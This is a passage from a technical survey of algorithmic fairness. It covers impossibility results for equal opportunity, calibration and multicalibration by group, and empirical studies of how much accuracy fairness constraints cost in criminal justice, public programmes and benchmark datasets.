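### When equal opportunity leaves only trivial accuracy

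Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity partly because it is compatible with perfect prediction. But Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* that when features don't determine the outcome, equal opportunity can make every rule that satisfies it trivially accurate, meaning no more accurate than making the same decision about everyone.

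One of their examples, scaled to 800 people, has two groups of 400:

| | People | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 300 | 0.45 |
| First group | 100 | 0.75 |
| Second group | 200 | 0.75 |
| Second group | 200 | 0.80 |

The most accurate rule rejects only the 300 people at 0.45 and is right 68.75% of the time. Its true positive rate is 0.36 in the first group and 1 in the second. The most accurate way to equalise these rates is to select everyone, because selecting a person at 0.45 adds only 0.1 expected mistakes, while rejecting anyone in the second group adds at least 0.5. This lowers accuracy by only 3.75 points, but the resulting 65% is no better than what is possible without the features.

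Pinzón and colleagues proved that such cases exist for any set of features with at least two possible values. They also proved that if each group includes some people with a risk above 1/2 and some below, there is always a rule that satisfies equal opportunity and is more accurate than making the same decision for everyone. The example above fails this condition because its second group has no one with a risk below 1/2. The running example meets it, and its accuracy under equal opportunity is 79.4%, compared with 51% for rejecting everyone.

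### Limited data and disparities without a constraint

Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study how limited data affect a developer who must use one linear model for two groups, as American lending law is commonly understood to require. They measure unfairness as the difference between the groups' prediction errors. By that measure, the most accurate rule in the running example is perfectly fair.

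Fallah and colleagues found that estimation error can have a small effect on the overall loss but a much larger effect on how the loss is divided between groups. For example, suppose a model has one coefficient β, and two groups' excess errors are (β − 1)² and (β + 1)². If both groups count equally, the best choice is β = 0, which gives each group an excess error of 1. An estimate of 0.05 raises the average by 0.0025 but makes the groups' errors differ by 0.20.

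In general, the overall loss rises with the square of the estimation error. Each group's loss also has a part proportional to the error itself, but these parts cancel in the total. For large samples with simple feature distributions, each group is about as likely to gain as to lose. A developer aiming for a particular balance between the groups may therefore miss it by a wide margin without noticing any change in overall performance.

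If the developer already knows how the features are distributed in each group, Fallah and colleagues recommend collecting more data from groups that have noisier outcomes or that count for more in the objective. If the developer has to estimate those distributions too, and the groups differ greatly, they recommend collecting more similar amounts of data from each group.

Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, argues that disparities arise even when no one imposes a constraint, because some groups' outcomes are harder to predict, data are limited, and models are too simple. Than measures fairness by the ratio ε, the average error outside a subgroup divided by the average error inside it, so that ε = 1 means equal errors. If no rule can bring the subgroup's error below e, and the subgroup is a share p of the population, then

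overall error ≥ εe if ε ≤ 1, and overall error ≥ (1 − p)εe if ε > 1

This follows from writing the overall error as the subgroup's error multiplied by p + (1 − p)ε. Suppose the lowest possible error is 0.19 in one half of the population and 0.05 in the other half. The most accurate rule has an overall error of 0.12. Requiring equal errors would raise this to 0.19, by making predictions worse for the second half without helping the first. The same inequality holds if the limit e comes from a model too simple to predict well for the subgroup, but a richer model could then lower e.

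The inequality implies a trade-off only when one group is harder to predict than the other. Than concludes that any rule is "either bad or unfair" whenever some error is unavoidable, but the running example is a counterexample, because both groups have the same unavoidable error and the most accurate rule treats them equally by this measure.

Than's result on limited data is weaker than it looks. It proves that every learning method has an expected ratio of at least 1/4 on some problem for which a perfect rule exists. A method with equal errors can satisfy this bound, so the bound doesn't make disparity unavoidable. Than also infers that strict relative fairness may require exponentially many examples. The argument replaces very small subgroup errors with a floor c, so that the ratio stays finite, and proves that a method's worst-case expected error is at least c(1 − p)/4. But the worst-case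 error doesn't depend on c, so the bound for c = 1 holds with or without a fairness requirement. It reflects the familiar fact that no method learns every possible problem well from limited data.

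## When does accuracy-trained learning fail to be calibrated by group?

Liu and colleagues' theorem implies that ordinary training should come close to calibration by group when the features reveal group membership, the data are plentiful and the family of models is rich enough. It also assumes that the model will be used on the same population it was trained on. Any of these conditions can fail in practice.

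### Features that don't reveal the group

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, simulated populations in which each person had a single feature and the researchers controlled how two groups differed. They trained models on 50,000 people, once with the feature alone and once with each person's group as well, and checked calibration on another 20,000. The models were gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees.

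In one simulation, the feature had the same distribution in both groups but raised risk in the first and lowered it in the second. At a feature value of −2, the true risk is 0.29 in the first group and 0.88 in the second. A model that doesn't use group membership can do no better than predict about 0.58 for everyone with that value, which is about 0.3 too high for the first group and 0.3 too low for the second.

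In another simulation, the feature behaved like a symptom. It had the same distribution in both groups among ill people, and also among healthy people, but half of one group was ill and only a tenth of the other. If a symptom is equally common among the ill and the healthy, having it leaves a person's risk at their group's rate, 0.5 or 0.1. A model that doesn't use group membership predicts a risk of 0.3 for someone with this symptom in either group. This model satisfies separation because its score depends only on the symptom. Adding group membership makes the model calibrated in each group but breaks separation.

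Models that didn't use group membership as an input violated sufficiency unless the feature accounted for the whole difference in risk between the groups, or the groups' features overlapped so little that group membership could be inferred from the feature. When group membership was included, the models were calibrated in both groups every time.

The effect was smaller on real data. Pfohl and colleagues used Californian census records to predict income above $50,000 and enrolment in public health insurance, and compared racial and ethnic groups. Miscalibration was minor in both tasks, but when the models weren't given the group attribute, the insurance model violated sufficiency for nearly every group, and the income model violated it for a residual category called "Other".

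In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) found larger calibration gaps. None of their models received the group as an input. They measured how detectable the group was by training a separate classifier to recognise it from the model's internal representation, the numbers the model computes from the features before it predicts. Detectability is 0.5 at chance and 1 when recognition is perfect. To measure the calibration gap, they took the difference between the base rate and the mean score in each group, then compared the two differences.

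Parikh and colleagues also tested methods that remove group information from the representation, which developers use to stop a model from treating race or sex as a shortcut. One version makes the representation similar between groups overall, which pushes the score towards independence. The other makes it similar between groups only among people with the same outcome, which pushes the score towards separation. To widen the difference in base rates, they deleted half of the positive cases in one group from both the training and the test data.

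| Dataset | Group detectability | Calibration gap, ordinary training | Gap, group information removed | Gap, removed within each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Dutch census | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| COMPAS | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Chest X-rays, edema | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
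| Chest X-rays, cardiomegaly | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The column for ordinary training fits the theorem well. Where detectability was above 0.9, the gap was 0.01 or 0.02, and elsewhere it was between 0.08 and 0.23. The Taiwan data had the lowest detectability but not the largest gap, which is to be expected because the gap also depends on how much the group matters for the outcome once the features are known.

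Removing group information widened the gap in all seven cases, although no method removed all of that information. Parikh and colleagues conclude that a model needs some information about the group whenever the group is related to the outcome. They still see a case for limiting it, because ordinary training encoded more than accurate prediction required.

### A change in base rates after training

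A model can be calibrated in every group when training ends and lose this later. Suppose a group's base rate changes, but the people with the outcome still have the same mix of features as before, and so do the people without it. This could happen if doctors adopt diagnostic criteria that detect a disease better in women. By Bayes' rule, everyone's odds of the outcome in that group are then multiplied by the same number:

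multiplier = odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate

If group B's base rate in the running example rises from 0.33 to 0.50, the multiplier on the odds is 1/0.49, or about 2.03. Group B members with a score of 0.6 had odds of 1.5 and now have odds of 3.05, which is a risk of 0.75. Those with a score of 0.1 now have a risk of 0.18, and those with a score of 0.9 have a risk of 0.95. Group A is unchanged, so a score of 0.6 now means a risk of 0.60 in group A and 0.75 in group B.

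The score is miscalibrated by a different amount in each group because each group has its own multiplier. If the multiplier were 2.03 in both groups, a score of 0.6 would correspond to a 75% risk in both. The score would still be miscalibrated, but it would satisfy sufficiency, and the same relabelling could correct it for everyone. A group's base rate can also change without affecting calibration. If group B gained members at risk 0.9 and lost members at risk 0.1, its base rate would rise, but each score would still correspond to the same risk.

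Selecting records by outcome has the same effect as changing the base rate. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the training data included 80% of the people with the outcome and 40% of those without it, in both groups. This doubles the odds of the outcome in the training data for everyone, so the scores still satisfy sufficiency but are no longer calibrated. In another simulation, the data included 80% of the people without the outcome in both groups, but 50% of the people with it in one group and 25% in the other. A model that fits those records perfectly gives a score of 0.4 to people whose true risk is 0.52 in the first group and 0.68 in the second. When inclusion depended only on the feature, the model stayed calibrated.

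Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates, then evaluated them on populations whose base rates were increasingly far apart. The calibration gap between the groups grew. In the models from which they had removed group information within each outcome, the separation gap stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03. Separation compares people with the same outcome, regardless of how many each group has, so the shift in base rates that breaks calibration by group leaves separation intact. A developer who knows the new base rates can restore calibration by applying each group's multiplier to its scores, if the law allows the use of group membership.

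### Small groups and simple models

Giving a model the group attribute doesn't always make it calibrated by group. In Pfohl and colleagues' income task, a single model with race and ethnicity among its inputs still violated sufficiency for the "Other" category. Training a separate model for each group fixed this. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model fitted the "Other" category poorly because that category had relatively few records.

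A family of models can also be too simple to capture how the groups differ. In the simulated population, the feature raises the risk in one group and lowers it in the other. A logistic regression with the group as an added term can shift a group's scores up or down, but it has a single slope for the feature. It would match the average risk in each group but still be wrong at both ends of the scale in at least one of them. Boosted trees succeeded here because they can learn a different pattern for each group.

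Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, looked for this problem in DistilBERT, a small language model. Surana trained it on 160,000 online comments to predict which ones people would label toxic, and tested it on another 20,000. The measure was expected calibration error, which sorts comments into bands by score (15 here) and averages the absolute difference between the mean score and the share labeled toxic in each band. The error was 0.013 overall and 0.010 for comments that mention no identity group, but higher for comments that mention any of eight groups. The table shows the errors for those groups under ordinary training and under two methods meant to help them.

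| Group mentioned | Test comments | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 566 | 0.029 | 0.069 | 0.007 |
| Male | 506 | 0.033 | 0.085 | 0.010 |
| Christian | 474 | 0.032 | 0.049 | −0.008 |
| White | 276 | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
| Muslim | 247 | 0.061 | 0.092 | −0.014 |
| Black | 146 | 0.085 | 0.230 | 0.027 |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | 0.087 | 0.153 | −0.004 |
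| Jewish | 83 | 0.134 | 0.160 | 0.011 |

Surana concludes that good overall calibration hid a fairness violation, which it could, since about 91% of the test comments mention no group. But the figures for ordinary training probably exaggerate the violation. Like the sufficiency gap, expected calibration error uses absolute differences, so random variation inflates it, especially in small groups. Parikh and colleagues avoided the measure for this reason. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 83 comments scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, chance alone would produce an error of about 0.13. Toxicity scores mostly lie near 0, which reduces the effect, but the gaps in the table still tend to be largest for the groups with the fewest comments. Surana's confidence intervals don't resolve this problem, because resampling a small group inflates the error again.

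The comparison between training methods is more convincing, since the groups are the same size in each column. Reweighting, which gives more influence to comments from rare combinations of group and label, tripled the gap for comments that mention white people. Such weights also change the base rates the model learns from, so they can cause the kind of miscalibration described above. Group DRO keeps raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. It evened out the gaps, but mainly by making the model much worse on comments that mention no group, where the error rose from 0.010 to 0.118. Surana also tried temperature scaling, which makes all the model's scores more or less extreme by a common factor. It changed nothing, because no single factor can correct errors that differ between groups.

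### Calibration over many overlapping groups

A model can be calibrated for women, men, younger people and older people without being calibrated for younger women. Suppose that younger women, older women, younger men and older men each make up a quarter of the population, with outcome rates of 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. A model that gives everyone 0.5 is right on average for each of the four broad groups, but it is off by 0.1 for every combination of age and sex. Recalibrating one group at a time doesn't reliably fix this, because correcting the model for one group can make it miscalibrated for another that overlaps with it.

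Multicalibration requires a score to be approximately calibrated for every group in a large collection at once. Błasiok and colleagues define it with test functions c, which take values between −1 and 1 and may depend on a person's features and score. A score is multicalibrated to within γ if, for every c in the chosen collection,

|E[ c · (Y − f(X)) ]| ≤ γ

The simplest test function is 1 for the members of a group who have a particular score, and 0 for everyone else. The left side is then the average error among those people, multiplied by their share of the population.

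The connection with accuracy comes from a short lemma. Suppose that some test function reveals a violation, so that E[c · (Y − f)] equals β and not zero. Replace the score f with f + βc. The expected square loss of the new score is

E[(Y − f − βc)²] = old loss − 2β² + β² E[c²]

Since c² is at most 1, the loss falls by at least β². If a new score is outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it to the nearest end of the range brings it closer to the outcome.

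In the example with four groups, let c be 1 for older women and younger men and −1 for everyone else. Then β is 0.1, the corrected scores are 0.6 and 0.4, and the loss falls from 0.25 to 0.24. Correcting any violation of multicalibration in this way makes the model more accurate. A developer can also apply the lemma repeatedly, finding and correcting violations until none larger than γ remains. Each correction lowers the loss by more than γ², and the loss starts no higher than 1, so the process ends within 1/γ² corrections, or 100 if γ is 0.1.

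The corrected model may fall outside the family the developer was choosing from. Adding a correction to a logistic regression usually produces something that is not a logistic regression, so the best logistic regression can be miscalibrated. A corrected neural network is still a neural network, with k + 2 more nodes if the test function takes k nodes to compute. Błasiok and colleagues use this fact to prove that minimising square loss yields multicalibration at all but a limited number of network sizes.

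They also avoid the exceptional sizes by letting training choose the size and adding a penalty of α/(k + 2) to the loss for each node. A correction then adds α in penalties. If it would lower the original loss by more than that, the corrected network would be better, so the best network can't have a violation larger than √α. With k = 10 and α = 0.01, this network has at most 1,200 nodes and is multicalibrated to within 0.1.

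The exceptional sizes may not be just a weakness of the proof. For a different family, models that can use only a fixed number of features, Błasiok and colleagues constructed cases in which the number of exceptions is within a constant factor, about 60, of their upper bound. In these cases, the outcome is the majority value of a person's yes-or-no features. If a model can't use k of those features, the majority value among those k helps predict its errors, so the model is miscalibrated for a group defined by them. Multicalibration also doesn't protect groups that the test functions can't identify from the features, which is again the problem of missing information.

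### When extra correction helps

The theorem applies only if ordinary training gets close enough to the lowest possible loss, and whether it does is an empirical question. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) studied this in 40,000 experiments on eight datasets of tables, images and text, with models ranging from simple decision trees to a language model with 90 million parameters. Correcting a model after training requires outcome data that the model hasn't fitted, so the researchers set some aside. For a fair comparison, they let the uncorrected models train on those data as well.

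Models that were calibrated overall without correction tended to be fairly well multicalibrated too. Explicit correction helped models that were initially poorly calibrated, and it could also help large image and language models. This pattern agrees with the theory for ordinary tabular prediction, but text models could still have hidden gaps of the kind Surana reports.

Hansen and colleagues found tasks in which a simpler correction, isotonic regression, gave better multicalibration than holding data back for an explicit correction (cited in Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026, *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*). Isotonic regression adjusts all scores, preserving their order and ignoring groups. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) reports that in a census task about laptop computers, isotonic regression reduced a measure of multicalibration error from about 0.05 to just over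 0.03, while Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, raised it to about 0.4.

The amount of data that calibration by group requires explains much of this failure. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) reports that for a finite collection of groups, a learner needs about 1/ε³ examples to guarantee a multicalibration error of at most ε. Roughly, the cube arises because scores accurate to within ε need about 1/ε levels, and estimating the outcome rate at each level to within ε takes about 1/ε² examples. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 0.1 takes a thousand examples, and an error of 0.01 takes a million.

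Rich collections of groups require more examples. Richness is measured by the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of people that the groups can divide in every possible way. A learner with unlimited computing power needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε² examples. Okoroafor's practical algorithm, which repeatedly searches for the group that best fits a set of weights instead of listing the groups, needs about d/ε³. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these come to 11,000 and 100,000 examples. Okoroafor also proved that, once d is at least about 1/ε, no method that relies on a reasonable number of such searches can do substantially better. These are worst-case guarantees, and an actual dataset may require far fewer examples. Still, they suggest why holding back part of a modest dataset for correction can do more harm than good.

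### Checking a given model

To check calibration by group, an auditor usually compares the outcome rate with the mean score in each band of a group's scores. Pfohl and colleagues offer a test of sufficiency that also explains differences in performance. They weight people in the whole population so that their scores have the same distribution as in one group, then compare the weighted results with that group's. In the running example, the positive predictive values of the most accurate rule are 0.79 in group A and 0.68 in group B. After weighting to match group A's scores, the value for the whole population is also 0.79, so the difference comes entirely from the mix of scores. A remaining difference would show that sufficiency fails, but an inaccurate model can still pass the test.

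Checking every group in a rich collection is harder. Okoroafor proved that for some collections, computing a given model's multicalibration error is intractable under standard assumptions, even though learning a multicalibrated model is tractable. An auditor therefore has to choose which groups to check.

In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a random forest to predict the outcome and count two people as similar if many of its trees sort them into the same final branch. They then cluster similar people into "pockets". They use a linear model to build a second set of pockets, which catches errors that follow a single strong predictor. On separate data, they estimate the average error in each pocket and the difference in that error between demographic groups. They test a pocket only if each group compared has at least 100 people,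 with at least 10 expected to have the outcome and 10 expected not to. The confidence intervals account for the number of pockets tested.

This separates two situations that can look the same when we compare whole groups. In the first, a model is wrong about a certain kind of patient, whatever their race, and one race has more such patients. In the second, the model makes different errors about similar patients of different races. Better prediction for that kind of patient would address the first situation, but not necessarily the second.

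Modenesi and colleagues planted errors in simulated data to test the audit. When the error affected one demographic group, the audit located it better than the strongest alternative way of grouping people in 15 of 17 scenarios. When the error affected everyone in some region, the audit beat every alternative in 12 of 15 scenarios at the smaller of two error sizes. It did badly when the error depended on a feature unrelated to the outcome, because the forest makes little use of such features. The false alarm rate was about 5% or lower, except in a test for errors affecting everyone, where it reached 9% when the records came from 150 units, such as hospitals, with correlated outcomes.

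In an audit on real data, APACHE IVa, a score that predicts deaths in intensive care, predicted more than twice the actual death rate in a low-risk subgroup that contained half of the stays. Two chest X-ray classifiers had no detectable error overall, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. A subgroup without a detected error may simply have too few patients, so the audit also reports how large an error the data can rule out. Such audits cannot detect a poor choice of outcome to predict. For example, an American health-care algorithm was roughly calibrated for patients' costs across racial groups, yet it understated how ill Black patients were.

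Often nobody has recorded the groups. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, showed what an auditor can still conclude by guessing membership from the features. If the guess is wrong for a share e of the population, then

calibration error for the true group ≤ calibration error for the guessed group + min(e, √(e × square loss))

These errors are averages within a group multiplied by the group's share of the population. Suppose the guess of group membership is wrong for 4% of people, the model's square loss is 0.135, and the guessed group shows no error. The true group's error is then at most 0.04. Scores are therefore off by at most 0.08 on average for a group that makes up half of the population, but could be off by as much as 0.4 on average for one that makes up a tenth.

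## How much accuracy have fairness constraints cost in practice?

In the running example, equal selection rates lowered accuracy by 7 points and equal opportunity lowered it by 1.6, but real populations have more than three levels of risk. Researchers who imposed fairness constraints on real data have reported anything from almost no loss of accuracy to a fall of nearly a third. The results vary partly because of differences in the constraints and the data, and partly because researchers measured the loss in different ways.

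### Violent crime in Broward County

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) made an early estimate of how much fairness constraints would reduce public safety when a court decides which defendants to detain before trial. They used ProPublica's records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. They trained a logistic regression on all the features except race, and it ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS did.

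Corbett-Davies and colleagues compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rates as medium or high risk. With no fairness constraint, the safest rule detains the people with the highest predicted risk. That rule detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. For each fairness criterion, they then found the thresholds that satisfied it while preventing as much violent crime as possible.

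| Constraint | Detainees whom the safest rule would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

They concluded that the trade-off can be large in practice. But the 9% is a share of the crimes committed by released defendants, not of the court's decisions. Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of those 700 commit a violent crime under the safest rule. A 9% increase is 6.3 more crimes. Because the number of detainees is fixed, the court also detains 6.3 more people who would not have committed one. That makes about 13 more mistakes in 1,000 decisions, so accuracy falls by only 1.3 percentage points.

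Words such as "large" and "stable" are therefore a poor guide when comparing studies. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) tested constraints on selection rates and error rates on five datasets and described accuracy as stable, with differences of up to 6 points. The measure that Corbett-Davies and colleagues chose suits their question, because a court would probably care more about 6 violent crimes than about 1.3 points of accuracy. They note that it excludes any long-term effects of detention.

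### Four programmes with a fixed number of places

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied four programmes that can help or inspect only a fixed number of cases. Three came from partnerships with public agencies, and the fourth is a hypothetical crowdfunding programme that they designed around public data.

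| Programme | Predicted outcome | Base rate | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 0.12 | 500 | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections, California | Serious violation within a year | 0.43 | 500 | Higher- and lower-income areas |
| Student support, El Salvador | Not returning to school | 0.25 | 10,000 | Students who are old for their grade, and others |
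| School crowdfunding, United States | Project not fully funded in four months | 0.24 | 1,000 | Schools with more and less poverty |

They measured performance by precision (also called positive predictive value), which here is the share of places that go to cases with the predicted outcome. They measured fairness by recall (also called the true positive rate), because it measures the share of people in need whom a programme reaches in each group. Before any correction, disparities in recall ranged from 50% in the mental health programme, in favour of white people, to 250% in the student programme.

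To correct a disparity, Rodolfa and colleagues used one cohort to calculate how many places each group needed to equalise recall, then gave that many places to the highest-scoring members of each group in a later cohort. This is a realistic test because an agency has to set its thresholds before it knows the outcomes. The correction substantially reduced the disparities in all four programmes, and precision never differed by more than one percentage point. In an initial experiment on the mental health data, they corrected every model they had trained, and precision fell by an average of 0.06 points.

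They also tested the differences in precision for statistical significance and found p-values between 0.47 and 0.84. P-values this large mean that chance could easily explain the differences, but they don't show that the true differences are zero. Suppose a correction replaces 50 of the 500 people on a list, and each person removed or added has a 50% chance of having the outcome. Chance alone then typically changes the number of correct selections by about 5, or one point of precision. Averaging over ten independent cohorts reduces this noise to about 0.3 points, so a test would still often miss a true loss of half a point.

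The small size of the observed differences is better evidence than the p-values. Even so, a one-point drop in precision on a list of 10,000 students means 100 fewer correct selections. If the list is drawn from 300,000 students, about the size of a yearly cohort in the data, that adds 200 mistakes: 100 students wrongly selected and 100 wrongly left out. Accuracy falls by only 0.07 points, so the change would be barely noticeable in an evaluation that reported accuracy alone.

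Rodolfa and colleagues offer the four programmes as counterexamples to the assumption that fairness greatly reduces accuracy, but not as proof that the loss is always small. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property taxes, also argues that trade-offs do not always arise in practice.

### Why a short list can make fairness cheap

The running example shows how much the number of places can matter. In it, 600 people have a risk of 0.9, with 500 in group A and 100 in group B. Suppose a programme has 200 places and fills them at random from these 600 people. About 167 places go to group A and 33 to group B, so recall is 0.23 in group A and 0.09 in group B. The programme can equalise recall at 0.18 by selecting 133 people from group A and 67 from group B. Everyone selected still has a risk of 0.9, so precision stays at 90%.

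With 600 places, the most precise rule selects everyone with a risk of 0.9, and recall is 0.69 in group A and 0.27 in group B. The ratio between the two is still about 2.5. But group B has no one left to select at 0.9, so equalising recall now means giving about 131 of group A's places to people in group B with a risk of 0.6. Precision falls from 90.0% to 83.4%, and accuracy over the whole population falls by 3.9 points.

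Rodolfa and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a similar explanation for their results. When places are scarce, the threshold is high, and many people on both sides of it have the outcome. Small changes to each group's threshold are enough to equalise recall, and the people who gain places are about as likely to have the outcome as those who lose them. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses of accuracy in programmes with more places, or where the model predicts much less well for one group.

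Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-constrained Fairness*, used six datasets to examine the effect of scarcity. For every selection rate from 1% to 100%, they compared a model's usual selections with a fair set of the same size. They expressed the loss as the number of swaps, in which one person's place goes to another, multiplied by the average loss per swap. A swap adds at most two mistakes, so a programme that selects 1% of people can't lose more than two points of accuracy under any fairness rule that keeps the number of places fixed. This limit doesn't apply to precision, which is measured only among the people selected.

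On four of the six datasets, the loss of precision was largest at low selection rates. Goethals and colleagues therefore agree only partly with Rodolfa and colleagues. They found that scarcity keeps this loss small only if the base rate is much higher than the selection rate and the model predicts well enough. In the running example, even a list of 200 would lose precision if group B had no one at 0.9.

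A constraint must also hold at the selection rate the programme will use. Rodolfa and colleagues trained a model with a constraint on false negative rates, then selected the 500 people with the highest scores. The resulting disparity was no smaller than with an unconstrained model.

### Comparing methods on equal terms

The measured loss also depends on how a developer satisfies the constraint. The simplest way is to set a separate threshold for each group, and many researchers have published more complex methods that they report to be better. Cruz and Hardt argue in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) that two errors have distorted comparisons between these methods.

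Suppose ordinary training produces a model that is 80% accurate and has a gap of 0.30 between the groups' error rates. Post-processing removes the gap and lowers accuracy to 76%. A new method gives 79% accuracy with a gap of 0.05, so it seems to have a three-point advantage. But researchers usually apply post-processing until no gap remains, while most other methods leave some gap. Post-processing that also left a gap of 0.05 might have reached 78%. Cruz and Hardt wrote a program that finds the most accurate thresholds for any permitted gap.

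The new method might also have started from a better score. Cruz and Hardt test this by reversing the correction, a step they call unprocessing. They keep the constrained model's score but set each group's threshold to maximize accuracy, ignoring fairness. If the new model is 82% accurate after unprocessing, the constraint lowered its accuracy by three points, not one, and its advantage came at least partly from a better score. The developer can then post-process that score too.

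Cruz and Hardt applied this procedure to 11,000 models. They used five large datasets from the US census survey, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each, and a smaller survey of medical spending. Their fairness criterion was separation by race, and they measured the gap as the largest difference between any two groups in either the true or the false positive rate. For each task, they trained 1,000 models using 20 combinations of learning algorithms and fairness methods, with 50 settings of each. They unprocessed all the models, picked the most accurate one, and post-processed its score to meet each permitted gap. On new data, the post-processed model matched or beat the accuracy of every other model at every level of fairness, within the margin of error.

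Training with a fairness method can still be useful. In three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate model was one that a fairness method had helped produce. Some constrained models were also more accurate on new data than unconstrained ones, but Cruz and Hardt point out that this may be because they used more computation. One of the methods, which combines several models, took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary version. To show that the constraint itself helped, a researcher would have to give the unconstrained model the same computing resources. Cruz and Hardt also mention two other explanations from earlier research: constraints can help when labels contain errors or when the population changes.

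The experiments also give indirect evidence that the unconstrained models were calibrated by group. Unprocessing barely changed these models, so they were already using nearly the best threshold for each group. Cruz and Hardt prove that this happens when scores are calibrated by group, because the best threshold is then the same in every group. That threshold depends only on how bad one kind of mistake is relative to the other, as with the lender's threshold of 6/7.

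Hardt and colleagues had already proved that post-processing is nearly optimal when the score is close to the Bayes score. Cruz and Hardt think modern methods get close to that score on large tables of data, which would explain their results. Other researchers have constructed cases in which post-processing does worse than other methods. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and their results on the medical survey, the smallest dataset, had wide margins of error. Their finding concerns which method loses the least accuracy, so it can't show that enforcing separation reduces accuracy only slightly.

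### One point or fifteen on the same data

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, ran eight evaluations of Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, a widely used post-processing tool. Two of them use the same data on law students to predict who will pass the bar exam. In the one that reports accuracy, results differ sharply between models when the tool equalises selection rates across racial groups.

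| Model | Gap in selection rates before | Gap after | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.336 | 0.012 | 1.0 points |
| Logistic regression | 0.329 | 0.010 | 14.8 points |
| Gradient boosting | 0.342 | 0.014 | 15.9 points |

The figures are consistent with Narla's statement that all three models cut the gap by 96% to 97%. Narla calls the random forest a counterexample to the idea that a large gain in fairness must reduce accuracy. But the other two models' losses can't be attributed to the fairness constraint alone, because the tool also changed what the decisions were meant to maximise. The original models used a threshold of 1/2, which suits ordinary accuracy. Narla had the tool maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the share of people without the outcome whom the rule rejects).

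Maximizing balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, can lower ordinary accuracy even without a fairness constraint. If the base rate is b, selecting a person with risk p raises the true positive rate in proportion to p/b and lowers the true negative rate in proportion to (1 − p)/(1 − b). The gain is larger than the loss when p is greater than b, so the best threshold for balanced accuracy is the base rate. If 90% of students pass an exam, the threshold moves from 0.5, which is best for ordinary accuracy, to 0.9, and the rule predicts that a student with an 80% chance of passing will fail.

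If 90% of students pass, predicting that everyone will pass is 90% accurate and gives every group the same selection rate. The logistic regression was 91.3% accurate before the correction, so equalizing selection rates need not lower its accuracy by more than 1.3 points. The random forest result also calls for caution, because a rule can equalize selection rates with little loss of accuracy by making almost the same prediction for everyone.

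Narla's evaluation of consumer loans also shows the change of aim. Before the correction, gradient boosting predicted default for fewer than 4% of borrowers. Afterwards it predicted default for about 40% in every income band, although only 20% defaulted. Goethals and colleagues had warned that in comparisons like this, some of the measured loss may come from selecting a different number of people. When they kept that number fixed on a law-school dataset, requiring equal selection rates lowered precision by an average of only 0.5 points.

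Narla acknowledges that separating the two effects would require an unconstrained model that also maximises balanced accuracy, which the study did not include. Another weakness of the comparison between models is that the tool chose its thresholds using the models' training records, which a random forest fits almost perfectly. Its training accuracy was 100% and 99.6% on two of the other datasets. Thresholds that work on memorised records may work badly on new ones. On those two datasets, the correction widened the random forest's gap, but it narrowed the gap when Narla chose the thresholds on separate records.

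Measured gains in fairness can be unreliable too. Narla measured the gap between the most and least favoured groups, regardless of their size, and the COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. For gradient boosting, the gap in error rates before correction was 1.00 with these groups and 0.30 without them. In a dataset of a few hundred students, correction lowered the random forest's accuracy by 7.6 points and widened its gap in selection rates from 0.24 to 0.36.

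### What explains the spread

The table sets out the main measurements. Except in Narla's evaluation, the constrained and unconstrained rules select the same number of people.

| Source and data | Criterion | Baseline | Measure | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corbett-Davies and colleagues, Broward County | Equal detention rates | Safest rule that detains 30% | Violent crime by released defendants | 9% increase |
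| Corbett-Davies and colleagues, Broward County | Equal false positive rates | Safest rule that detains 30% | Violent crime by released defendants | 7% increase |
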